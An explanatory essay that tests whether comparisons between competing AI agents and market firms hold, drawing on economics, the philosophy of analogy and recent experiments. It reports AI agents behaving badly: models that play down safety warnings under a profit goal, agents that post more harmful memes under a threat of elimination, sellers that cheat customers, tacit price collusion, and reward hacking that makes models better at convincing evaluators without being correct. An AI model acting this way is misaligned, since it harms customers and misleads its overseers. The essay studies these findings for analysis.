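# AI agents in competition and markets: what the comparison can and cannot show

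## What a market is, and what it means for AI agents to compete

AI systems that act on their own now set prices, place orders and bid against one another, and researchers have begun to study what happens when only some of them can come out ahead. People often explain the results by comparing these systems with firms in a market. Firms have to please customers to stay in business, so competition might also keep AI agents useful and honest. But firms also pollute, fix prices and cut corners when a competitor does, so competition might lead AI agents to behave badly in the same ways. Both conclusions come from economics, where they depend on a market having specific features, and many experiments on AI agents lack some of those features.

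### Agents and misalignment

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most of today's agents combine a large language model (a program that learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it) with software that lets the model use tools such as a web browser or a company's ordering system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents act with little or no human oversight. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) quotes an instruction that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman imagined giving an agent: make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The agent would have to work out the rest, including whom to buy from and what to charge.

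An agent is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its users, or the people its actions affect, want. Those two groups can disagree. According to Bengio and colleagues, the context determines whether the intentions that count are those of developers, users, a community or society as a whole. If a shop's pricing agent finds a way to keep prices high, it is aligned with the shopkeeper, who wants high prices, but not with the customers, who want low ones. Because buyers and sellers want different prices, a claim that a market agent is aligned should specify with whom.

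### Three kinds of reward pressure

Reward pressure is anything that pushes an agent towards a measured result, including reward during training, a goal in the agent's instructions, and a threat to remove agents that do badly. Discussions of competing agents often don't distinguish between these, though they work in different ways.

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it produces, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic checker, such as a test of whether code works. The model carries the change into later tasks even if nobody mentions a reward again. Problems arise because the score is a simplification. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces them partly to the way training reduces many human values to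 one number or a pass mark. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. Training can also improve behavior. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulated marketplace, agents trained by reinforcement learning with the stated aim of "economically aligned" conduct outperformed leading general-purpose models.

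A goal in the instructions doesn't change a model's weights and affects the model only while the instructions are in its context. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight models the role of financial assistant at an invented manufacturer. Each read a document containing an ambiguous warning, such as accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters while the company's safety coordinator played them down. Adding an instruction to "maximize profitability" raised the share of responses that accepted the reassurance by 6.8 percentage points, and recommendations to tell the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. In a further run with four models, a goal of safety alone moved judgments by only 0.6 points, so the effect depended on which goal was given. It also varied widely between models. Two shifted by more than 15 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model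 barely moved. The study deliberately used borderline cases, and when the danger was plain, every model raised the alarm whatever its instructions.

The threat of elimination adds a consequence, since agents that miss the target are removed. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social network in which agents post memes to earn "karma", a score modelled on upvotes. Some of the memes they could choose were harmful, with slurs, mockery of disabled people or invented claims about public figures. The study varied each form of pressure separately across 1,089 decisions by three models. An instruction to chase karma aggressively did not raise the share of harmful picks, and neither did threatening language or a target of 50,000 karma instead of 25,000. A rule that removed agents below 50,000 karma, even in calm wording, raised the share from 29.6% to 38.8%.

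The size of that rise is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 1 to about 17 points, and a separate breakdown in the same paper puts the effect of adding the rule nearer 20. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) uses a similar set-up, in which an agent managing a company's financial records faces dismissal if the company keeps losing money, and some models behaved riskily there too.

An instruction to maximise something changed the behaviour of several of So's models but had no clear effect in Sakib and colleagues' network. The instruction may have added little there because the meme-posting agents were already playing for points. Either way, anyone claiming that "reward pressure" corrupts agents needs to say which kind of pressure they mean.

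### What makes something a market

Goods can change hands through theft, gifts or government orders. According to CORE Econ's *Capitalist institutions*, part of an online economics textbook, markets differ from these in three ways: each transfer is made in return for another, both sides take part voluntarily, and competition limits the price that either side can set. People trade voluntarily because they expect to gain. If a buyer would pay up to £4 for a drink that costs the seller £1, then at a price of £3 the buyer gains £1 and the seller gains £2. Economists call this combined gain of £3 the surplus, and the price determines how the two sides share it.

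Markets need several things to work. Buyers and sellers usually trade for money, which is how prices form (*Markets*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013), and prices let a buyer compare sellers who have never met. Property matters because nobody will pay for something anyone may take. Contracts let people trade on promises about quality or later delivery, provided that somebody enforces them. Success and failure have consequences because firms can enter and exit the market, and a firm that makes no profit eventually cannot pay its staff, shrinks and closes. Repeat dealing gives sellers who want customers to return a reason to treat them fairly. *Defining Markets* (Jackson, 2019) treats markets as voluntary exchange that institutions organise to make trade easier.

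*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) is about markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a car mechanic does. When GPT-5.1 agents met only once and no rule made the seller liable, trade largely broke down. Letting them deal over several rounds brought buyers back into the market and made it much more efficient, but cheating remained widespread, apparently because the AI buyers looked mostly at prices. Repeat dealing normally protects customers because they punish sellers who cheat them, and these buyers mostly did not.

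In a contest, unlike a market, a judge or a score picks the winner, as in an architecture competition or a chess tournament, and there is no exchange or price. A seller has to offer something that a buyer, who is free not to buy, prefers to the alternatives, while a contestant only has to satisfy the judge or score well. Both sides of a sale can gain from it, but a contestant can rise in the ranking only if another falls.

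By this definition, the simulation that Sakib and colleagues call a market is a contest. A formula awards the karma, a rule removes the losers, and nobody buys a meme or can refuse one. The people a harmful meme insults have no part in the decision, so the harm to them is an externality, meaning harm to outsiders that no price reflects. *Agent Bazaar* comes closer to a market: five firms buy supplies and set prices over 365 simulated days, consumers buy from the cheapest firm they can see, and firms can go bankrupt.

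Some experiments combine a market with a contest. In Vending-Bench Arena, the simulation behind *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), four agents typically run vending machines at one location for a year. They set their own prices, buy stock from suppliers, serve the same customers and can email one another, so the simulation is a market in most respects. It is also a contest, because it scores each agent on its total profit. The instructions ask for a profitable business and neither encourage nor discourage deception or collusion.

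### Nash equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Two sellers, A and B, have vending machines side by side. Each drink costs its seller £1 to stock. Every morning, each seller sets a price of £3 or £2.50 without knowing the other's choice. Each day, 100 customers buy one drink each from the cheaper machine, or split evenly between the two if the prices match. If both sellers charge £3, each makes a daily profit of £100. If both charge £2.50, each makes £75. If one charges £2.50 and the other £3, the cheaper seller makes £150 and the other makes nothing.

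| | B charges £3 | B charges £2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges £3** | A earns £100, B earns £100 | A earns £0, B earns £150 |
| **A charges £2.50** | A earns £150, B earns £0 | A earns £75, B earns £75 |

If B charges £3, A earns £150 by charging £2.50 and £100 by charging £3. If B charges £2.50, A earns £75 by charging the same and nothing by charging £3. A therefore does better at £2.50 in either case, and so does B. Both charge £2.50 and earn £75 each, although they would earn £100 each if both charged £3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party has a choice that is better for it whatever the other does, but both end up worse off when both make that choice than if neither had. Both charging £2.50 is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Both charging £3 is not, because either seller could gain £50 by cutting its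 price to £2.50.

An equilibrium is a prediction about what the competitors will choose, not a judgment of whether those choices are good. Here the sellers' dilemma benefits the customers, who together pay £250 a day instead of £300. If the sellers skipped a safety check instead of cutting prices, the same arithmetic could describe a race to the bottom, in which rivals gradually give up something they all value.

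The prediction also depends on the rules of the game. Suppose the sellers meet every day with no known last day. A seller who cuts the price earns an extra £50 once. If the other seller then switches to £2.50 permanently, the first seller loses £25 on every later day and is behind from the fourth day. Both sellers staying at £3 can then also be an equilibrium. Economists call this tacit collusion when it happens without an explicit agreement.

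Language models have shown both patterns. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), where sellers choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, the agents produced close to the Nash quantities against opponents programmed to play Nash. Two agents running on GPT-4, a model from 2023, produced less than that when they faced each other, which kept prices up.

Software agents, unlike human sellers, might also be able to read each other's source code and base their choices on it, as Hadfield and Koh note. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The two vending machines could therefore both charge £3 from the first morning.

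### Three levels of competition

"AI agents compete" can refer to competition between agents inside a single AI system, between agents that trade for different people, or between the companies that build and sell AI.

Agents inside one system may share a fixed budget of computing time, or a designer may make them compete to get a better answer. In both cases, one owner writes the rules and cares about the combined result. *The Energy Society* (2026), a relevant simulation, ties each agent's survival to the cost of its own computing. The earlier studies it reviews had conflicting results. Survival pressure in a debate made agents too combative and worsened their performance, while scarcity in a simulated society led to more cooperation.

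Agents that buy and sell for people or firms have different owners, who want different things. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in return for payment from the other, and can spend the money on something its user cares about more. Here the agents themselves compete, but on behalf of their users.

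Companies that build AI compete for customers, even though their agents may never interact. People at these companies decide how long to test a model and what to train it for, under pressure from competitors. That pressure can affect the agents through training.

A finding at one level need not hold at another. For example, quiet mutual adjustment serves the owner when two warehouse robots do it, but cheats customers when two rival sellers' pricing agents do it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of agents go wrong. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can fall into conflict, and agents that ought to be rivals can collude. The paper also points out that agents aligned with different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge. Two perfectly obedient assistants,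 for instance, may try to get the same holiday booking for different users.

The comparison with markets therefore raises two questions: whether competing agents behave like market participants, and what follows if they do. The early evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), AI traders took part in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both make offers, and trading settled at the competitive outcome less reliably than it does among humans. In Sakib and colleagues' network, the best harmful meme could expect to earn about half as much karma as the best harmless one, so a firm comparing expected returns would not have chosen the harmful memes. Many of the market experiments are also small, often with two agents and a fixed protocol, according to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026). Even if agents do behave like market participants, the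 consequences depend on which kind of market behaviour they show. The two vending-machine owners act as firms do whether they undercut each other or hold at £3, but their customers pay £50 a day more when they hold.

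## How a comparison with markets can support a conclusion

Someone who expects two AI-run vending machines to undercut each other's prices because two shopkeepers would is arguing from analogy. An argument from analogy takes something known about a familiar case, the source, and infers that it also holds for a less familiar case, the target, because the two are alike in other ways. Scientists and judges have long reasoned this way, and philosophers have studied what makes such arguments good or bad.

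### Likenesses, differences and causes

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out a standard framework for analogies in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) retells her simplest example, which is about whether people might live on the moon. The Earth and the moon are both spheres, so their shape belongs to the positive analogy (the known likenesses). Only the Earth has an atmosphere, so that belongs to the negative analogy (the known differences). The Earth also has people, which someone who has not yet checked the moon would place in the neutral analogy (features not yet known to be likenesses or differences). A comparison involving vending machines can be sorted in the same way.

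| Shopkeeper with a vending machine | AI agent running a vending machine |
|---|---|
| sees the price next door | sees the price next door |
| can change the price every morning | can change the price every morning |
| loses savings if the business fails | has no savings |
| matches a neighbour's price cut | ? |

Counting the similarities between AI agents and market participants does not show whether a conclusion about markets also holds for the agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with the search for life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Antarctica is more like the cold Mars of today than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold works against life, so the comparison gives more support for life on the warmer Mars, even though it resembles Antarctica less.

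Whether a comparison with markets supports a conclusion about AI agents depends on whether the features they share produce the result. Hesse required a causal link between the shared features and the result in the source (here, markets), and required that the target (AI agents) not lack anything essential to that link. Paul Bartha's theory is looser, requiring a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the result, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. Easwaran's review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha's 2010 book, explains that some features are critical to the connection and others are secondary. One shared critical feature can make the conclusion plausible, but the argument fails if the target is known to lack any critical feature, however many secondary features match.

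Whether an AI agent's lack of savings matters depends on why shopkeepers match price cuts. If they do it for fear of losing the savings they put into the business, an agent without savings may not follow. If they do it because matching earns £75 a day and keeping the old price earns nothing, what matters is whether the agent tries to earn more.

Hesse's demand for a causal link can be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too. The guess was sensible even though he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one, but he added, "Let the experiment be made." This looser standard is fine for a guess that someone is about to test, but not for deciding how to govern AI agents. Economists can usually name the causes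 of what happens in markets, so there is little reason to leave them out of the comparison.

Hesse also distinguished material likeness from formal likeness. People can notice a material likeness, such as that between an echo and a reflection, before they have a theory. Two systems are formally alike when they fit the same mathematics. For example, the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow times a constant. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are similar.

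The prisoner's dilemma provides a formal likeness between markets and AI agents, since one payoff table can describe two shopkeepers or two AI agents. Formal likenesses can support predictions. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the same equations describe both. But formal likenesses are easy to find, and some support no such prediction. "Is the same colour as", said of swans, and "is the same length as", said of lines, obey the same logical rules, but the fact that swans of one colour cluster is no reason to expect lines of equal length to cluster. We can use a payoff table to predict what competing agents will do only if their choices follow the payoffs, and we have to study the agents to find that out.

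Even a good analogy only shows that its conclusion is worth investigating. Easwaran notes that this is largely because analogies consist of old evidence. Someone who compares shopkeepers with AI agents already knew the facts about both. People debating AI often overlook this limit. Barnett (2024) complains in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* that people consistently mistake analogies for arguments, and that the analogies suggest a specific, credible model of AI where none exists.

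### Is the whole market like one misaligned AI?

People compare AI with markets in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some liken the whole market to a single misaligned AI. Others liken many competing AI agents to traders in a market. Evidence for one comparison does little to support the other.

Bloomberg Law's *What Markets Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the US stock market to a single AI. It opens by describing the market as a system that takes in billions of data points, makes major decisions and, critics fear, does not share our values. *A market is a neural network* makes the comparison in more detail. In a neural network, simple units pass numbers along weighted connections, and training works backwards from errors in the output to adjust the weights. In a market, firms pass goods along a chain that ends with consumers, and money flows back to the firms,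 which then buy more inputs and produce more. The worry is that the market supplies whatever people will pay for, including things they cannot stop buying.

A commenter objected that a trained network can handle inputs that were not in its training data, while a market needs sales feedback to find the right quantity of a new product. The reply was that markets do adapt to new conditions, though they learn continuously and probably forget old data faster than networks do. The essay also leaves open whether satisfying consumers amounts to maximising any well-defined function. The answer decides whether the comparison holds literally, because calling the market a misaligned agent implies that the market pursues something.

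Economists usually describe an agent's goal with a utility function, which scores every outcome so that the agent always prefers the one with the higher score. A market may have no utility function even if each of its traders has one. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used to argue that markets in general don't have one, and a case with two traders shows why.

Alice and Bob own peppers and mushrooms. Doubling her peppers pleases Alice twice as much as doubling her mushrooms, and Bob's tastes are the reverse. With p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice's utility is log p + ½ log m and Bob's is ½ log p + log m. An outsider offers them 60,000 peppers in exchange for 10,000 mushrooms.

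Suppose Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, while Bob has a handful of each. Only Alice can supply the mushrooms, so she decides whether the trade happens. To make up for losing half her mushrooms, she needs about 1.41 times as many peppers (the square root of two). The offer gives her 1.5 times as many, so she accepts. Now suppose Bob is rich instead, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. He needs four times as many peppers to make up for losing half his mushrooms, but the offer gives him only three times as many, so he refuses.

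| Who owns nearly everything | Peppers | Mushrooms | Going price of a mushroom | Answer to the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 120,000 | 20,000 | 3 peppers | yes |
| Bob | 30,000 | 20,000 | 3 peppers | no |
| Bob | 120,000 | 20,000 | 12 peppers | no |

The going price is the rate at which the rich trader would be indifferent to swapping one more mushroom. It is the same in the top two rows, so someone who knew only the price could not predict whether the offer would be accepted. Knowing the total stock of goods would not help either, because in the bottom row Bob owns exactly what Alice owned in the top row, yet he turns down the offer she took. A single utility function over the pair's total goods would have to imply the same choice both times.

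The members of a group want different things, and how much each member's wants count depends on what that member owns. Trade changes who owns what, so the group may not have a fixed goal. If Alice's and Bob's shares of their total wealth never changed, together they would buy what a single consumer with a mixture of their tastes would buy. But when wealth moves from one to the other, that imaginary consumer's tastes change.

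Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, proved that for private goods, one imaginary person with the same kind of preferences as the members of a population can stand in for all of them only under very restrictive conditions. Everyone's utility must rise in a straight line with consumption, so that a tenth mushroom is worth as much as the first, and any differences between people's preferences must enter as a separate added term. Logarithmic utilities like Alice's and Bob's don't meet these conditions. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it rules out a stand-in of the same kind as the members but leaves open whether some other function could describe the group.

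### Contracts that turn a group into one agent

The case for treating a group as one agent starts from money that the group could have gained but didn't. Suppose someone offers Alice and Bob a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice vetoes it. Bob then vetoes a deal that gives Alice $3 and costs him $1. If they had accepted both, each would be $2 better off. A single agent that cared about their total money would have accepted both deals, so Wentworth took such refusals as a sign that a market is not one agent. Nate Soares replied that traders who really wanted the money would find a way to get it, for instance by agreeing in advance to accept both kinds of deal.

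Wentworth came to accept this view, and *Why Not Subagents* explains the reasoning with an example of two friends sharing a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They start with mushroom and swap only when both agree. Suppose the only swaps on offer are from mushroom to anchovy and from anchovy to pepperoni. John vetoes the first and David would veto the second, so they are stuck with mushroom even though both would rather have pepperoni.

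John and David can do better with a contract. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. A lottery decides whether each promise takes effect, with the odds set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Overall, they have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which they both prefer. As long as some improvement like this remains, they have a reason to sign another contract. When none is left, the pair's choices follow a single ranking of pizzas, as one agent's would.

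The argument has weak points, some of which Wentworth acknowledges. John and David must agree on which offers are likely to come, and their negotiations must not break down. A reply under the post also argued that the friends could avoid the loss without settling on a single ranking if they looked ahead and rejected any series of swaps when another available series would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. Wentworth answered that they would need to know in advance which offers were coming.

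Much therefore depends on how easily traders can write and enforce such contracts. The post challenges economists by arguing that if no single agent can represent a market, someone should be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts. But arranging them among millions of strangers is expensive, so many of these gains probably go unclaimed. AI agents might find it easier, especially if they can read each other's code. Some of the contracts they make could harm customers, though. If two vending-machine agents agree to keep their prices at £3, both sellers gain and their customers pay more.

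"One misaligned AI" is therefore a loose description of today's markets. The worry about products people cannot stop buying does not depend on that description, because it requires only that firms selling such products earn more and grow.

### Explaining, predicting and choosing remedies

Comparing competing AI agents with traders requires facts about the agents and the rules they compete under, but it does not require the market to have a goal. How much evidence is needed depends on what the comparison is for.

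A comparison with markets can help explain behaviour that researchers have already seen in AI agents, but similar behaviour can have different causes. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light at particular frequencies for the same reason that a tuning fork gives off sound at a particular pitch. They searched for the frequency patterns of vibrating objects, until quantum theory supplied an entirely different explanation. If AI sellers lie to customers, they may do it because lying wins sales from a rival, but they may also have picked up lying in training or misread their instructions. To test whether competition is the cause, an experiment has to run the same agents on the same task with and without a rival. If the lying continues without the rival, competition does not explain it. An explanation should also allow for market selection, in which the firms still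 in business look profit-seeking because the others have closed.

A prediction of behaviour that nobody has seen yet must rest on a cause that will operate in the new setting, with nothing there to cancel it. Beta-blockers affect heart rate in animals by blocking the receptors for adrenaline, and adrenaline affects the human heart in the same way, so we can reasonably expect the drugs to affect human heart rate too. When the mechanism is less certain, each step needs its own test. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that it also relieved pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it did.

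Similar caution applies to AI agents, even when only the opponent changes. In the production experiments described earlier, a forecast of how two GPT-4 agents would play each other, based on the games against programmed opponents, would have been wrong. To make a forecast useful, researchers should state in advance which agents it covers and what result would count against it.

The comparison needs the most support when it is used to choose a remedy, because a remedy that works on firms may depend on something agents lack. A fine deters a firm because its owners lose money and can order the managers to stop. If a regulator fines an AI agent, its owner pays, and the agent changes only if the owner rewrites its instructions, retrains it or replaces it. Even a correct explanation of why agents cheat, such as that cheating is profitable, doesn't show that a fine will work, because nobody may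 catch them. The best evidence is a trial that compares agents with and without the remedy and runs long enough to show what the agents do instead of the behavior it targets.

English judges have dealt with a version of this problem by extending a remedy only to cases where the reason for it was present. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger-beer maker liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle, partly because the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. Courts later applied the same duty to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. They did not apply it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

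### A test for comparisons with markets

Testing a comparison with markets means identifying what causes the result in the market, then checking whether the same cause is present among the agents. Economists have sometimes already identified the cause, as with the invisible hand theorem, which comes with a list of conditions.

If nobody can name what causes the result in markets, the comparison is only an illustration. If that cause is missing among the agents, the comparison doesn't support the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true for another reason. If the cause is present, the conclusion is worth taking seriously and testing. By then, most of the support comes from evidence about the agents, and the market comparison has mainly helped to show where to look.

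Competition keeps sellers honest in markets because cheated customers notice and take their business elsewhere. The comparison supports the claim that competition keeps AI sellers honest only if AI buyers do the same. The GPT-5.1 buyers described earlier had the chance to do so and mostly did not, so the comparison does not support the claim for them. It might support it for buyers that keep a record of who cheated them.

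Competition pushes firms to pollute because polluting is cheaper. If it pushes AI agents into harmful behaviour in the same way, that behaviour should be more profitable for them. In Sakib and colleagues' meme network, harm was already the less profitable choice, so this explanation does not fit. A remedy that makes harm unprofitable, as a pollution tax does, might therefore achieve little there.

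## When rivalry serves the customer

In 1776 Adam Smith described a merchant who seeks only his own gain but, as if led by an invisible hand, does some good for the public. Economists later proved a version of this idea, the first welfare theorem. People who expect competition to make self-interested AI agents serve customers well rely on something like this theorem, whose conditions are explicit enough to check.

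### The first welfare theorem

The theorem is about a market in competitive equilibrium, where everyone treats prices as fixed, buys what they like best of what they can afford, and finds a willing seller. The outcome is efficient, meaning no rearrangement of the goods could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

The proof is short if people only swap goods that already exist. Suppose another distribution would be better for Ann and no worse for anyone else. Ann's new basket must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their present one, or they could have bought it and had money left for something more. Together, the new baskets therefore cost more than the present ones. But they contain the same goods at the same prices, so they must cost the same, which means the better distribution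 cannot exist.

The proof works only under certain conditions. People must take prices as given. If a vending machine's owner can charge £3 for a drink that costs £1 to stock, a customer who would pay £2 walks away, and £1 of surplus is lost. Markets must be complete, meaning people can trade everything they care about, including the quality of what they buy. Trades must not impose costs on outsiders, who have no chance to refuse them. And people must be able to rely on the other side to deliver.

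Groups of AI agents seldom meet all these conditions. The sellers in Vending-Bench Arena set their own prices against a few rivals, so they are not price-takers. The GPT-5.1 buyers described earlier could not judge what they needed, so they could not pay extra for honest service. Sakib and colleagues' meme network had no prices, so the theorem does not apply to it. Experiments often meet the delivery condition because software carries out each trade, but agents outside a simulation have no such assurance.

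The proof also assumes that Ann buys what she likes best. When an AI agent shops for her, this holds only if the agent has accurate information about her tastes and acts on it. A market among misaligned agents could be efficient with respect to the agents' goals and still leave their users with things they don't want. An efficient outcome can also be unfair, such as one in which a single person owns nearly everything.

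The theorem also assumes equilibrium, so it does not show how traders who know only their own costs and tastes would find the right prices.

### Order from the rules of an auction

In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published experiments in which people found competitive prices. He used a double auction, in which a trade happens when a buyer's bid meets a seller's asking price. Most large stock exchanges work this way. Each trader knew only their own limit, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept.

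In one version, 11 buyers have limits from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and 11 sellers have the same set of limits. At $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so $2.00 is the competitive price. The traders can gain at most $7.50 in a round, which they do if the five buyers with the highest limits trade with the five sellers with the lowest. A sixth pair, both with limits of $2.00, can trade but gains nothing. The market's efficiency is the share of the $7.50 that the traders obtain. They lose some of it when they fail to trade or when the wrong people trade. For example, a buyer with a limit of $1.75 and a seller with a limit of $0.75 both gain from a deal at $1.25, but that buyer has taken a cheap unit that someone else valued more.

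*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* reproduces figures from Smith's work in which the average price among his traders rose from $1.80 in the first round to $2.03 in the fifth. The gap between individual prices and the competitive price of $2.00 shrank by about 70%, though nobody had told the traders what that price was.

Markets can be efficient even when the traders have no good sense. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced people with programs that made bids and offers at random. The only constraint was that no buyer could bid above its limit and no seller could ask for less than its cost. That was enough to bring efficiency close to 100%.

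The market above helps explain why. A buyer with a limit of $3.25 who bids a random amount up to that limit bids above $2.00 about 38% of the time. A buyer with a limit of $2.25 does so 11% of the time, and one with a limit of $1.75 never does. The buyers with the most to gain therefore tend to trade first, as do the sellers with the lowest costs, although no program is designed to seek a profit. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

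Other economists have questioned parts of this conclusion. They point out that prices in these simulations never really settle the way they did among Smith's traders, and that the ban on losing trades is artificial. The ban also makes some of the programs' decisions for them, because avoiding losses is a large part of trading sensibly.

### Language models in the same auction

Language models did worse than random traders in a similar auction, despite being far more sophisticated. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, published in September 2026, used Smith's design with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running on the same model. Each experiment had five rounds of up to 300 turns. At each turn, a randomly chosen trader saw the best current bid and asking price and the history of offers, and could then improve on an offer or accept one. The traders were told to maximise profit. The study ran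 ten experiments with each of three models from early 2026.

| Traders | Trades per round | Average price | Price scatter | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 5 → 6 | $1.80 → $2.03 | 11.8% → 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | $2.33 → $2.13 | 27.6% → 11.7% | 79% → 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | $1.94 → $2.24 | 24.7% → 28.1% | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 47% → 67% |

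The arrows run from the first round to the fifth. Price scatter is the typical distance of individual prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. GPT-5.4 mini was the only model whose prices moved steadily closer to the competitive level, as human traders' prices did, but its scatter in the last round was still three times that of Smith's traders.

Haggling was the main reason for the lost trades. Most offers improved on the previous one by a single cent, which preserved the trader's profit but used up turns. Closing a $1 gap that way takes about 100 offers, a third of a round. GPT-5.4 agents mostly refused to accept an offer until the gap had almost vanished, so many rounds ended before willing buyers and sellers had traded. Gemini agents would accept a gap of about 50 cents. According to the study, more turns might have produced more trades, but a market that takes longer to reach equilibrium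 is still less efficient until it gets there.

The models also made the opposite bargaining mistake. In GPT-5.4's markets, when a seller made the first offer, the first buyer to respond nearly always bid its full limit, and sellers did the same when a buyer went first. They gave up their whole profit in that opening offer, although they could have started with a better price and revised it later.

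The smallest of the three models produced the most efficient markets. The study wasn't designed to compare model sizes, so this could be a quirk of these three, but it shows that a more capable model doesn't automatically make a better market. Gode and Sunder's random programs, which never hold out for a better price, came closer to full efficiency than any of the models, although the markets differed in their details.

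### Motives behind a market outcome

Programs that trade at random can produce an efficient market, so an efficient outcome does not show that the traders were skilled, well-intentioned or even trying to profit. The average price can also be misleading. In GPT-5.4's first round, it was exactly $2.00, but the traders obtained less than half of the possible gain.

A poor outcome does not show bad intent either. Economists often treat prices above the competitive level as a sign of collusion because they assume sellers would otherwise reach that level. GPT-5.4 mini's average price was above $2.00 in every round, although the agents had no private channel and were not told to cooperate. One-cent undercutting, which some researchers have read as a sign of collusion among AI sellers, was how most of these agents ordinarily traded. Because every trader ran on the same model, a shared habit could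 also look like an agreement. Before calling a price collusive, researchers need to know what the same agents charge when they cannot collude.

Motives still matter, since GPT-5.4's determination to get the best price made its markets worse. But identifying motives requires controlled comparisons, like the one described earlier for AI sellers that lie.

### Advisers with opposite biases

AI companies compete to give advice, and their models may be biased in the companies' favour. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied a user who can ask several AI models for help with a decision. Each model's provider wants to steer the decision for its own ends. They proved that under certain conditions the user does about as well as she would with a single, perfectly aligned model, even if none of the models is aligned with her.

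The central condition is that the user's interests lie close to some weighted average of the providers' interests. Write u(a, y) for how much the user gains if she takes action a when the state of the world is y, and U₁, U₂ and so on up to Uₖ for how much each of the k providers gains. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

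|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The constant is there because adding a fixed amount to someone's score doesn't change what they prefer. The number ε is the largest error in the match. The convex hull of some points is the set of all their weighted averages. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three points it is a triangle.

The paper's main example is a doctor who consults medical AI models with links to drug companies. Suppose each patient needs either drug A or drug B, and the doctor scores 10 points for prescribing the right one and 0 for the wrong one. Provider A gets the same score as the doctor, but gains 6 points when the doctor prescribes drug A and loses 6 when the doctor prescribes drug B. Provider B has the opposite bias.

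| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor | Provider A | Provider B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| A | B | 0 | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| B | B | 10 | 4 | 16 | 10 |

Neither provider is aligned with the doctor. When a patient needs drug B, provider A still prefers drug A (6 points to 4), and provider B is equally biased toward its own drug. But their biases cancel, so the average of their scores exactly equals the doctor's score and ε is zero.

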